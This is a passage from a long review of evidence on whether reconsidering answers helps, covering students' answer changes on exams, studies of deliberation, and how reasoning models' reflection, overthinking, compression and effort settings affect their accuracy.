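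The break-even arithmetic gives some reason for caution about Kim's assumption. Students probably skip the questions they feel sure about, and most of those answers are right. If 95% are right, a second look raises the score only if it corrects wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it changes right answers to wrong ones. In Hardy's first experiment, students had to look at every answer again, and the first rate was about six times the second. That was more than enough to raise their scores, because only two-thirds of their first answers were right. Students may be much less likely to change a right answer when they are sure of it, which would make Kim's assumption safer, but that also needs evidence.

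Computerised exams remove some of the uncertainty because they record which questions people revisit. In the licensing exam that Ouyang and colleagues studied, the net gain was about 0.012 of a mark per revisit, or one mark for every 84 questions revisited.

### Tests with and without review

*Reviewing and Changing Answers on Computerized Fixed-Item Vocabulary Tests* (Vispoel, 2000) measured the effect of reviewing directly by letting some examinees return to their answers and preventing others from doing so. Kim describes the experiment as randomised. Examinees who could review changed 3.63% of their answers, with 2.25 wrong-to-right changes for every right-to-wrong one. About 45% changed at least one answer, and among those whose scores changed, people who gained outnumbered people who lost by 2.44 to 1. But examinees who could review did not differ significantly from those who could not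 in the number of correct answers or in estimated ability. Allowing review made the test take 35% longer.

These results are compatible because so few answers changed. Even if nobody had swapped one wrong answer for another, 2.25 gains per loss would have raised scores by only 1.4 percentage points. Differences between two groups of people could easily hide an effect that small. Examinees who knew they could not return may also have taken more care the first time, which would offset part of the benefit. Kim raises a related concern, that forbidding review may change how people behave in other ways.

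Vispoel (1998) had earlier found much the same in *Reviewing and Changing Answers on Computer-adaptive and Self-adaptive Vocabulary Tests*, which used tests that adjust their difficulty to the examinee. Examinees changed 5.23% of their answers at a ratio of 2.92 to 1, and review added 41% to testing time. Estimated ability again did not differ significantly between examinees who could review and those who could not. In both experiments, stronger examinees gained more from reviewing.

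Two other comparisons suggest that review makes little difference to test results. In *The Effect of Review on Student Ability and Test Efficiency*, Lunz, Bergstrom and Wright randomly assigned 220 students to a version of an adaptive test that let them revise their answers at the end. The students' estimated abilities before and after revision had a correlation of 0.98, so revising hardly changed their ranking. Measurement Research Associates, a testing consultancy, grouped candidates by how long they spent reviewing each question, from under five seconds to more than twenty, and found no significant difference in their scores. But the candidates chose their own pace, and if weaker candidates needed longer, that could have hidden a real benefit of reviewing.

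Giving people a rule for when to change answers has not worked better than letting them decide. *A Closer Look at Using Judgments of Item Difficulty to Change Answers* (2005) compared six strategies for an adaptive test, in which the difficulty of the next question can hint at whether the last answer was right. Examinees did best on average when they reviewed and changed answers in their usual way. They evidently had information about their own answers that the strategies did not use.

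### Confidence at the first answer

In a 2015 article for The Conversation, the psychologist Couchman described two studies of how sure students felt when they first answered exam questions. In the first, he and his colleagues asked students taking a real psychology exam to mark each original answer as "known" or a "guess", and to note whether they later changed it. Most changes led to the right answer. When students kept an answer they had been very unsure of, they were wrong more than half the time. In the second study, students rated their confidence from one to five, and most of the answers they decided to keep were right.

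The students' early confidence ratings therefore distinguished the answers they were right to change from those they were right to keep. After the first exam, most of the students said an original answer was more likely to be correct than a changed one, although their own papers showed the opposite. Couchman thinks people soon forget how sure they were, so he recommends that students write down their confidence in each answer and use these ratings when they review. Every student in the studies seems to have recorded these ratings, however, so we cannot tell whether doing so raised their scores or only revealed judgements they would have made anyway.

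Low confidence does not always justify a change. On a true/false question, a student should switch as soon as the first answer seems more likely wrong than right. With four options, a student might give the first answer a 40% chance of being right and each of the others 20%. The first answer is then probably wrong, but it is still the best choice. A good reason to switch has to favour a particular alternative. A 1983 study by Skinner, which Procop and colleagues cite, fits this reasoning. When students were confident about the change itself, about 75% of their changes were from wrong to right.

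In their first experiment, Hardy and colleagues found that each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale almost doubled the odds that a first answer was right. Making students write out their reasons did not strengthen this relationship in either experiment. Its one effect in the second experiment was to make students more confident that they would remember the material. They rated this likelihood 2.48 out of five on average, compared with 2.10 for students who had not explained their answers, but they had not scored any higher.

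Confidence can also mislead. Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook (2011), in *Intuition, Reason, and Metacognition*, asked people to give the first answer that came to mind on reasoning problems, rate how right it felt, and then take as long as they liked to give a final answer. People thought for longer and changed their answers more often when the first one felt less right. But answers that came to mind easily tended to feel right whether or not they were, so a person with a quick, wrong answer may see no reason to reconsider it.

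### When more thought adds little or does harm

In the exam studies, second thoughts at worst make little difference on average, but some psychologists have argued that deliberation can make judgements worse. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, asked 49 students to taste and rate five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked for a consumer magazine. Half the students first wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking each jam. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the trained tasters' ranking, compared with 0.55 for the other students. In a second experiment, students who analysed their reasons for choosing psychology courses were less likely to pick the courses that earlier students had rated highly.

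Wilson and Schooler argue that people do not have full access to the causes of their preferences. When asked for reasons, people mention what is easy to put into words, such as a jam's texture, and then adjust their opinion to fit. Deliberation could plausibly go wrong this way, but a preference for jam, unlike an exam question, does not have a correct answer. The experiment was small, and it showed that students moved away from expert opinion, which is weaker evidence of error than a switch to a wrong answer.

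A stronger claim about the harm of deliberation has not replicated well. *On Making the Right Choice* (Dijksterhuis et al., 2006) reported that people choosing between cars with many features did better after a few minutes of puzzles than after the same time spent thinking about the choice. Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) repeated this kind of experiment with 399 participants, under the conditions most likely to produce the effect, and found no advantage for distraction. They also reviewed the earlier experiments and found that the positive results came from small samples. The failure to replicate removes a reason to think that deliberation harms complicated choices, but it does not directly test Wilson and Schooler's result, because their comparison group was not given a distracting task.

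Findings that people answer better when made to think harder have failed to replicate too. Alter and colleagues (2007) gave 40 students three short problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Students solved more of them when they were printed in a hard-to-read typeface, supposedly because it made them reason more carefully. Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, combined the original data with 16 replication attempts and found that the typeface had no effect on the number of correct answers. Hardy and colleagues also did not reproduce the earlier benefit of written explanations, although their second experiment had enough participants for a good chance of detecting it.

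Doctors are useful to study because they have expertise and strong reasons to diagnose correctly. Norman and colleagues (2014), in *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors*, gave 204 Canadian medical residents 20 computer-based cases. They told one year's group to work as quickly as they could without making mistakes, and the next year's group to be careful, thorough and reflective. The careful group averaged 89 seconds per case and the quick group 69, but their accuracy was almost identical, at 45.0% and 44.5%. In both groups, residents took longer on the cases they got wrong than on those they got right. Because the groups came from different years rather than random assignment, differences between them could have hidden a small benefit from the careful instructions.

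Monteiro and colleagues (2015), in *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors*, studied changes of diagnosis more directly. Forty-seven residents diagnosed 16 cases and could then go through them again and revise their answers. They changed 8% of their diagnoses, and their average score rose from 1.20 to 1.22 out of two, a statistically significant but tiny improvement. The residents tended to reconsider diagnoses that were wrong, but they usually could not then produce the right one, which suggests that they lacked knowledge more than time.

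Reviewing a diagnosis can help more when there is a specific error to correct. Mamede and colleagues (2010) first asked residents to judge whether the diagnoses supplied with six cases were correct, then gave them new cases to diagnose, some of which resembled the earlier ones but had different causes. Second-year residents often repeated the earlier diagnosis in these misleading cases. They then reviewed those cases, listing the findings that supported and contradicted each possible diagnosis, and their accuracy rose to nearly the level they had reached on cases without a misleading resemblance. The residents already knew enough to make the right diagnosis, and the procedure made them look at evidence they had overlooked. In Monteiro's study, residents reviewed in their own way, and the design did not induce a particular error for them to correct.

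Some research also questions how often correct answers come from deliberation. In one of the three problems in the typeface experiment, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs ten cents, but the correct answer is five. The usual account is that people who get it right first think of ten cents and then correct themselves.

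Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The Smart System 1*, tested that account with two-response experiments. Participants first answered under a tight deadline while holding a pattern in memory, which left them little opportunity to deliberate. They then saw the problem again and answered with no time limit. Across seven studies, many people whose final answer was right had already been right the first time. Szaszi and colleagues (2017) found something similar by asking people to think aloud. When people reached the right answer on problems of this type, 77% of the time they had started with it or with a line of thought that led to it.

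Deliberation helped some people in the two-response studies correct a wrong first answer, but most people who started with a wrong answer also ended with one. Anyone who saw only the final answers would have overestimated how much deliberation helped, because the better reasoners were more often right from the start. Reasoners who begin with the right answer may still use the extra time to check it or work out how to justify it. That could help someone else decide whether to believe them, even though it doesn't improve the score.

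### What carries over to reasoning models

The selection problem applies to any reasoning model that itself determines which answers to reconsider. If its traces contain more wrong-to-right changes than right-to-wrong ones, that is evidence about the questions on which it changed its answer unprompted. Making it think longer about every question also extends its reasoning on answers it would otherwise have left alone. A larger share of those answers may be right, in which case the extra reasoning may do more damage than the original ratio suggests.

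Researchers can study the effect of review more easily in models than in people. Kim could not know what would have happened to answers that students never reviewed, but a researcher can save a model's initial answer and run a review on it. Zhang's experiment did this for all 1,319 arithmetic problems, so its correction and damage rates include answers the model might never have chosen to revisit. Because a model's output can vary between runs, a careful comparison also needs several runs with and without the review.

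Confidence could help a model choose which answers to reconsider, if it predicts that model's errors. The human studies suggest recording confidence when the model first answers, as Couchman's students did, before further reasoning can change it. They also suggest checking confidence against accuracy, since an answer that comes easily can feel right when it is wrong. Like a student facing four options, a model also needs a reason to prefer a particular alternative before it abandons its first choice.

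Students' chance to retrieve something new may transfer less well to reasoning models. A student who returns to a question has often answered others in the meantime, and one of them may have contained a clue or brought back a forgotten fact. In Procop and colleagues' survey of pathology programme directors, those who didn't warn trainees against changing answers most often said that it depended on the situation. These directors thought that an examinee who later remembered something important should probably change the answer, but one who was still merely unsure should not. Students also get a break from their first line of thought, as in Hardy's first experiment, where they spent five minutes listing countries between the two passes.

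A model that keeps reasoning about the same question has neither the break nor the other questions. It may still recall a relevant fact or try a different method, and it can get new information if it has access to a search engine or a calculator. But its earlier text, including any mistakes, usually remains in its context and can influence what it writes next. Starting again without the old trace removes that influence and lets the model try retrieval again, but it does not supply knowledge the model lacks. Missing knowledge was also the main obstacle for the residents in Monteiro's study.

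## How answers change within a model's reasoning

Reasoning models rarely change an answer once they have stated it in their trace. Kang and colleagues examined what eight models wrote after their first candidate answer on five sets of mathematics problems, from the fairly easy MATH-500 to the AIME2024 and AIME2025 competition problems. They called the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection. Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer.

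Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens, but average accuracy rose by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points between the first candidate answer and the final one.

### How much reflection corrects

A small gain in accuracy can remove a large share of a model's errors. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B scored 92.2% on its first candidates and 97.4% on its final answers, eliminating two-thirds of its errors. On AIME2024, where it had more errors to correct, it rose only from 81.7% to 82.1%. Across the 40 combinations of model and problem set, accuracy rose in 35, stayed the same in two and fell in three, by about two points at most.

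Human checkers rejected roughly 6% of the marked candidates, and these errors may account for some of the gain on easier problems. If the marking software mistakes an intermediate result for an answer, it records a wrong first answer that the model then appears to correct. A few such mistakes would matter on MATH-500, where the whole gain was about five points.

The 90% figure is a share of reflections, not of questions, and it gives easy problems more weight because most of the models restated their answers more often on them. Qwen3-8B, for example, gave 6.9 candidate answers per trace on MATH-500 and 3.7 on the harder AIME2025. A model that writes the same correct answer seven times adds six confirmations to the total.

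Other researchers have also found little correction after a first answer. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1's checks after an initial answer repaired only five failed answers, and all five repairs were to formatting. According to Hu and colleagues, some researchers argue that reflection keeps reasoning from collapsing, while others argue that it is often superficial.

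Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *FoE* that a model's first solution is usually its best. They compared first solutions with later ones, leaving out cases where both were right. Qwen3-8B went from right to wrong in 15.5% of the remaining cases on AIME2025 and from wrong to right in 5.4%. By contrast, Kang and colleagues found a net gain of 2.9 points for the same model and problems.

Another result from Jiang and colleagues suggests that their count overstates the harm from continued reasoning. Qwen3-8B scored 61.1% on AIME2025 in their tests, which, combined with their count, implies that about 65% of its first solutions were right. Yet it scored only 61.3% when they stopped it before it went on to later solutions. Their stopping rule may have worked imperfectly, but a four-point gain should have been easier to see. They also capped outputs at 16,000 tokens in these tests, about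 the average length of a Qwen3-8B trace on AIME2025 in the other study. If the same cap applied to their count, some of the apparent right-to-wrong changes may be traces that reached the cap before finishing.

### What models learn from reflective examples

Models trained on long, reflective traces do better, which is odd if reflection corrects so little. To test what such training adds, Kang and colleagues collected traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B that ended correctly and contained the right answer more than six times. They made six training sets by cutting every trace after its first candidate answer, after its second, and so on up to its sixth, and having the original model write a final answer from there. They trimmed each set to 28 million tokens. Because longer traces use more tokens, the set with six candidates per trace covered only 3,405 problems, while the set with one candidate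 covered 6,754.

They then fine-tuned two ordinary language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on each set. With traces from Qwen3-8B, training on six candidates instead of one raised accuracy by 4.05 points on average. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for 0.3, even though the models wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per trace. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, the total gain was similar, at 3.8 points, but corrections accounted for 1.15 of them.

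In a second experiment, the researchers tried to teach correction directly. For about 6,000 problems, they had one trace in which the model corrected a wrong answer and another in which it only repeated a right one. They built training sets in which the share of correcting traces ranged from none to all. Changing that share made almost no difference. Accuracy varied by at most 1.7 points with no clear trend, and when the trained models produced a wrong candidate answer, their next one was right only about 4% to 6% of the time.

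Reinforcement learning also seems to improve models mainly through better first answers rather than reflection. When the researchers compared two models before and after this training, the smaller one had gained 7.7 points from better first answers and 0.1 from reflection. The larger one had gained 4.6 and 0.3, respectively.

Kang and colleagues suggest that a reflective trace shows several approaches to one problem, so a model trained on it can solve more new problems at the first attempt. They did not test this explanation, and the models they fine-tuned were small. Still, their results weaken the common inference that models with long traces score well because they use the extra text to fix mistakes. The training that lengthened the traces may also have improved the models' first answers, which would explain the higher scores.

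### Right answers that models lose

Caldarella and colleagues found that answers changed far more when they forced one at every line break. For each question, they recorded the earliest point at which the forced answer was right, starting before any reasoning. This let them separate harmful overthinking from what they call verbose overthinking, in which the model finishes with the right answer and the extra reasoning only wastes tokens.

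The harm rate is the share of all questions on which harmful overthinking happens. It therefore equals the score a model would get by stopping at the first correct cut minus the score it gets from its full trace. The table gives results for two models that reason about text, on AIME2025 and on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

| Model and test | No thinking | Full trace | Stopped at first correct cut | Harm rate |
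|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3, AIME2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, AIME2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

Thinking raised accuracy by at least 18 points in every row. But also in every row, on at least a fifth of the questions, the model had a correct forced answer and did not keep it. On GPQA, these questions made up half of those Qwen3 got wrong in the end.

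A model can lose many correct answers this way and still show a large net gain. Out of every 100 GPQA questions, Qwen3 answered 37 correctly without thinking and about 56 with it. If it kept all 37, thinking corrected 19 of the other 63 answers and spoiled none. But in some of the 22 harmful cases, the model's answer without thinking may have been right. If it was right in all 22, thinking corrected 41 answers and spoiled 22. The published totals are consistent with both extremes, so the share of correct no-thinking answers that thinking spoiled could be anywhere from zero to about 60%.

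The same pattern appeared in five models that reason about images. Stopping at the first correct cut would have raised their accuracy by nearly 10 points on average. Caldarella and colleagues also found that a hundred lines after the first correct cut, only about 20% of the answers were still right. However, the traces averaged about 17 lines, so this figure comes from a few unusually long ones, probably on questions the models found difficult.

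Another model, Qwen3.6-35B, examined 4,842 harmful traces from the image models. It compared each full trace with the part up to the last cut at which the answer was still correct, and labelled the new mistake as a visual, logical or calculation error. Calculation errors were never the most common type for any model on any test. Misread images were often the most common on tests that depend on looking closely, and made up 74% of the mistakes for one model. On more abstract problems, the models more often drew conclusions that their reasoning did not support. One model correctly answered that krill would decline if gulls disappeared, then changed its answer to herring, although by its own explanation herring would increase.

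These labels rest on the assumption that the model had a reason for the right answer it later abandoned. The judge had to pick a category even in doubtful cases, and no category covered right answers that were only guesses. It could have labeled those cases as logical errors, which included any unjustified change of answer. The analysis also left out the text-only models, so different types of error may explain the losses on GPQA and AIME2025.

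### Stated answers and forced answers

Models cannot have replaced correct stated answers with wrong ones nearly as often as the forced answers suggest. On AIME2025, Qwen3-8B averaged 3.7 candidate answers per trace, so 100 traces contained about 270 reflections after the first answer. If fewer than 10% of these changed the answer, there were fewer than 27 changes. Accuracy rose by about three points, so corrections must have outnumbered losses by about three. There were therefore at most 12 losses, compared with 33 per 100 questions by the forced-answer method. Different settings may explain part of the gap, but how the two teams measured answers probably explains more.

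When Datta and colleagues forced Qwen3-8B to answer at several points in its reasoning on mathematics problems with numeric answers, the answer changed at least once in 79% of traces. Models rarely change an answer after stating it, so many of these changes probably happen before the model states its first candidate answer, and some correct answers may be lost then.

Many forced answers are also temporary guesses. In the same traces, the forced answer changed 9.3 times on average, but only 1.7 of those changes remained after the researchers filtered out brief flips. When researchers interrupt a model partway through a calculation, it has to give an answer, which may not reflect any conclusion it has reached.

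*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models had already settled on an answer by cutting traces at the same points and asking for the answer in two wordings. If a model had settled, both wordings should have produced the same answer, even if it was wrong. Early in the trace, the answer depended on the wording. The two wordings were almost equally accurate across 46,360 pairs, so the answers did not differ simply because one wording was worse. Jiang and colleagues also found that answers forced early were fragile, and they stopped a model only when four differently worded prompts produced the same answer.

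Forced answers are much more reliable when the model has just stated an answer in its reasoning. When Kang and colleagues cut traces at a candidate answer to build their training sets, the model gave a different final answer less than 0.5% of the time. They had selected traces that ended correctly and repeated the right answer many times, so the rate would probably be higher on problems the model struggled with. Still, the result suggests that an answer the model states on its own is usually a better guide to its final answer than one it is forced to give.

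*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes being able to give the right answer at some point from continuing to give it at every later point. Harmful overthinking requires only the first. The paper also discards replies in which the model keeps calculating after its reasoning is cut off, because the extra work would make the answer seem available earlier than it was.

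The score for stopping at the first correct cut also counts lucky guesses as successes, and Qwen3's traces on GPQA averaged about 125 lines, which leaves room for many guesses. On a four-option question, eight independent random guesses would include the right answer 90% of the time. Successive forced answers are far from independent, so the real chance is lower. But a model that wavers between a few options before picking the wrong one may well have given the right one at an earlier cut.

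Caldarella and colleagues reply that guessing should then be most common on multiple-choice questions, where it is easiest. They found the opposite in the image models. Among questions with a right forced answer somewhere in the trace, the share with a wrong final answer was 0.24 when the model had to write its own answer and 0.11 when it could choose from a list. This is good evidence against blind guessing as the main explanation, since a model is unlikely to get a free-form answer right by chance.

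It does not rule out informed guesses. In the brick-counting example, a model that is unsure whether two bricks are missing has only a few plausible counts, including 5 and 6. It could switch between these without ever having a good reason to prefer 6.

The comparison also pools questions from different tests without matching them for difficulty. One model's final accuracy was 83% on science diagrams and 48% on visual mathematics problems. If the free-form questions were harder on average, models would have had more wrong final answers, and so more chances to have abandoned a right answer along the way. The text results add to this doubt. GPQA is multiple-choice, yet Qwen3 ended wrong on 28% of the questions it had right at some cut, a higher share than the image models had on free-form questions. Qwen3's traces were also much longer and had many more cuts.

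A fairer test would ask the same questions in both formats, and count a right answer only if it held for several steps and under more than one wording. Caldarella and colleagues tried a second wording with one image model, and the questions ranked in much the same order of difficulty. This shows that their measure is repeatable, but it doesn't rule out guessing, because a question that is easy to guess would be easy to guess with either wording. Until someone runs the fairer test, it is safest to treat the 22% on GPQA as an upper estimate of how often Qwen3 reached a right answer for good reasons and then abandoned it.

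### How the first step steers the rest

Models may rarely correct an answer they have stated, partly because later reasoning builds on what they have already written. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, researchers generated 64 traces for each of 60 AIME problems. They took the text before the model first wrote "Alternatively", a word that often marks a new approach, and had the model answer from that text alone. When this early answer was wrong, accuracy after the full trace was 40% lower on average than when it was right. Differences in problem difficulty could explain part of this gap, but the gap remained among problems of roughly similar difficulty.

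In a second experiment, the researchers changed the first step. They took a correct final write-up, removed the sentences that gave away the answer, and used the rest as the start of a new trace. In another version, they also changed the right number by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. They then added "Alternatively" and let the model continue.

| Model | Accuracy after correct start | Accuracy after altered start |
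|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

Since only the number differed, these drops are strong evidence that a wrong result in a model's own trace can mislead it. Qwen3-8B also reached a wrong final answer more than a quarter of the time after a correct start. The prompt pushed it to look for an alternative, so this rate doesn't show how often it would abandon a sound solution without that prompt.

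Models recover better from mistakes that are less closely tied to a finished solution. The same researchers chose 53 competition problems with flawed first steps that two smaller models had failed to recover from. Most of the eight models they tested scored between 3.7 and 11.4 points lower when they continued from the flawed step than when they started fresh. The largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, scored 47.2% and was unaffected. This shows that a flawed first step need not lower a model's score, though one model is not enough to establish a trend.

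Timing may matter too. Jiang and colleagues inserted a prompt pointing out an early error into Qwen3-8B's reasoning traces. While the model was still on its first solution, it fixed the error 67% of the time. In later solutions it did so about 5% of the time, and more often reworded the text but still relied on the mistake. When the researchers corrected an early error themselves, the errors that followed from it fell by more than half. So a model that fails to correct an error late in a trace might have corrected it if prompted earlier or if the faulty text had been removed.

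### Compressed models

Developers often quantize models, storing their numbers with fewer bits to save memory, and this compression can make the models lose many more right answers. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) tested five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used GPT-5 to classify the smallest model's errors on MATH-500, after adjusting its instructions until it agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time. They counted an error as overthinking if the model reached the right answer in its trace but did not commit to it.

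At its normal precision, the smallest model made 72 errors on the 500 problems, 19 of them from overthinking. After one form of 3-bit compression, it made 265 errors, 139 of them from overthinking, and its traces grew from about 5,200 tokens to 23,400. Overthinking here is a broader category than harmful overthinking, because it includes traces in which the model kept starting new lines of reasoning and never gave a final answer.

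In a token-by-token comparison, the compressed model differed most from the original where the original was already uncertain, especially on words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively". Small numerical errors at these points can make a model reopen a question it has already solved.

In one test, researchers made 50 words that signal reconsideration less likely to appear. Overthinking errors in a compressed model fell from 139 to 58, and accuracy rose from 47.0% to 61.2%. Making 50 random words less likely did not help. This is some of the best evidence that unnecessary reconsideration causes errors, because the researchers changed how readily the model reconsidered and its accuracy improved. Part of the improvement may have come from more reasoning traces reaching an end.

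The full-precision models also gained from this change, by 0.8 to 3.4 points on average. Lotfi and colleagues report the best of several settings for each model, so these gains are probably somewhat overstated. Model size again made a difference. The same 3-bit compression that nearly halved the smallest model's score on MATH-500 lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's average score across five tests by only 4.0 points.

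### Which models these results cover

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Researchers need that access to cut a trace or add text to it. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* found that the interfaces of closed models generally did not allow this. Most of the models studied are small and date from 2025. The main large models are Qwen3-235B-A22B and the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-0528, which gained only about 1.5 points from reflection.

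A newer audit, *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), includes Qwen3.5-4B and the 2025 model gpt-oss-20b, both also small. It found that accuracy generally rises as these models reason, but they still sometimes lose a right answer, at rates that vary a good deal with the model and the test.

The harm rates in particular should not carry over directly to stronger models. A model can only show harmful overthinking on questions it finally gets wrong, so one that solves 97% of AIME2025 cannot have a harm rate above 3% there. On problems hard enough that it makes many errors, it could still often change right answers to wrong ones. Measuring this would require hard problems with checkable answers and access to the model's reasoning traces.

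## Experiments that vary how long a model thinks

Outside researchers usually cannot cut or edit a closed model's reasoning trace, but they can often choose how long the model thinks. Several teams varied thinking time in 2026, many with stronger models than the trace-cutting experiments used. Most reported only accuracy at each level of reasoning effort, which gives the net gain but not the correction and damage rates.

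### Two ways to compare short and long reasoning

A researcher can give a model the same questions at every reasoning-effort setting. Any reliable difference in accuracy must then come from the setting, not from differences in the questions' difficulty. But the setting may change more than how long the model thinks. According to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3 enforces a thinking budget by interrupting the model's reasoning, while Kimi K3's developers penalised over-budget attempts during training. A "high" setting may therefore mean very different things in different models.

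The alternative is to let the model choose its own length, collect several answers to each question, and compare the short ones with the long ones. This only works when comparing answers to the same question, because models reason longer on hard questions. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens on easy questions and gets 95% right, and 10,000 tokens on hard questions and gets 40% right. Pooling the two sets makes long reasoning look harmful, even if the model would have got only 10% of the hard questions right with less thinking.

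Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, avoided this problem by sampling five answers to each question, ranking them from shortest to longest, and averaging accuracy at each rank. Each rank includes one answer to every question, so the questions are equally difficult at every rank.

Their method controls for differences between questions but not between attempts at the same question. A model that makes an early mistake may write more because it keeps running into contradictions. Its long answers will then be wrong more often, even though their length didn't cause the errors. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) cites several earlier findings that shorter answers are more accurate on average, but we would expect this whether longer thinking causes errors or early errors cause longer thinking. Where the two designs give different results, the one that sets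 the effort is better evidence of whether thinking longer causes errors.

Gema and colleagues used both designs. They gave Claude and open-weight models a token budget along with words such as "think harder", and set OpenAI's models to their built-in low, medium and high effort levels. Larger budgets led to longer reasoning, though the correlation was modest.

### Counting, grades and logic puzzles

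Gema and colleagues set out to build tasks on which more thinking would lower accuracy, so their results show that such tasks exist but not how common they are.

The simplest task was counting. One item begins "You have an apple and an orange" and ends by asking how many fruits you have, with up to five irrelevant statements in between, many of them about probabilities. For example, a statement might give a 60% chance that the apple is of a particular variety. The answer is still two, but a model that treats every number as relevant may try to use the 60%, perhaps by calculating an expected number of fruits. In the traces the researchers read, models typically started on the distractors, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the distractors and finished wrong, when stopping at the simple answer would have been right.

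All the models were almost perfect on these items with little or no reasoning. As Claude Opus 4 thought for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 85–90%, both when the researchers set its thinking budget and when they compared answers of different lengths. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell much further on items with five distractors, from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. That drop did not appear when the researchers set R1's budget, so much of it may reflect attempts that had already gone wrong. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable, though it also wrote shorter traces.

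When the distractors were snippets of Python code, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80% with a larger reasoning budget. R1's accuracy hardly changed, and o3's improved.

Models kept their high accuracy as they reasoned for longer on three standard sets of arithmetic word problems (MultiArith, ASDiv and GSM8K) and on GSM-IC, a version of GSM8K with irrelevant sentences added. So irrelevant material isn't enough to make longer thinking harmful. In the counting items, however, the real question is trivial and the distractors look like a harder, more interesting problem.

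The second task used real data on 500 students. Models predicted each student's grade, on a scale from 0 to 10, using facts such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Study hours had the strongest correlation with actual grades, at 0.73. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on study hours. With larger reasoning budgets, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which predict grades less well, and its errors grew. Wilson and Schooler described something similar in their jam tasters, who shifted toward reasons that were easy to put into words.

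Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse with more thinking, but several other models had no clear trend and Qwen3-32B improved. When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades, every model predicted grades more accurately, and extra thinking made little difference for most models. The reasoning traces suggest that the models looked for the most similar students among these examples and could check their assumptions against them.

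The third task consisted of 200 logic puzzles in which clues determine facts such as who lives where and who does which job. When the models chose how long to think, all three that the researchers describe in detail did worse on their longer answers. But when the researchers set the budget, Claude Opus 4 improved, got worse and then recovered, and most of o3's changes were within the margin of error. Only R1 got clearly worse in both designs.

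Gema and colleagues conclude that models overthink more when they choose how long to think. Their reading of the traces also fits the simpler explanation that mistakes make answers longer. In the shortest answers, models worked through the clues in order, while in the longest they tested one hypothesis after another, particularly when trying to resolve contradictions. A model that has misapplied a clue will run into more contradictions, and so write more.

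### Newer models and large gains

More thinking can also raise accuracy greatly. Five benchmarks from 2026 compare effort levels on models released since Gema's study, and together they show both large gains and losses.

- Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, asked models to find the shortest path through 100 mazes from a picture.
- Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models shuffled statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" about as many as 1,024 people, then asked about the order of two of them.
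- Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026), in *SciResearch-Eval*, had models measure the thermal properties of a simulated material. Models could design experiments, but the simulator they used to interpret the results sometimes left out relevant physics.
- Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CaveBench*, showed models seven images from inside a piece of physics apparatus and asked which hidden controls somebody had operated at each of six steps.
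- Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, tested tasks that require looking at an image repeatedly, such as tracing a tangled rope.

| Task | Model | Lower effort | Higher effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | GPT-5.5 | 15% (none) | 96% (medium) |
| Mazes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% (none) | 2% (low) |
| Ordering people | GPT-5.4 | 77.1% (none) | 99.9% (high) |
| Thermal properties | Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% (medium) | 97% (extra-high) |
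| Thermal properties | Claude Fable 5.2 | 80% (low) | 99% (default) |
| Hidden controls | GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.5% (low) | 74.0% (high) |
| Hidden controls | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5% (low) | 8.0% (high) |
| Repeated looking | GPT-5.5 | 2.4% (none) | 10.6% (extra-high) |

The figures for thermal properties are the share of true values that fell inside the model's stated 95% ranges, on tasks where the simulator was missing some physics. The other figures are the share of questions answered correctly.

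In the mazes, nearly all of GPT-5.5's gain came from the first step up. It solved 15 with no thinking, 92 at low effort and 96 at medium. Without thinking, it solved all eight mazes with few or no walls, so it could read the pictures, but it solved only two of the 15 in a group with walls on a quarter of the cells. With thinking, models typically copied the maze into a text grid and tried routes one step at a time. This is slow, but finding a route requires many small steps, which a model can't carry out if it answers at once.

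The ordering task shows the same pattern. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 77.1% with no thinking to 97.7% at low effort, and the next two levels added only about two points. But Jiang and Zhai point out that the task has a shortcut. The question is always about the first and last people in the order, so one statement about either person settles it. The gain may therefore come more from finding the right statement in a long list than from chaining a thousand deductions.

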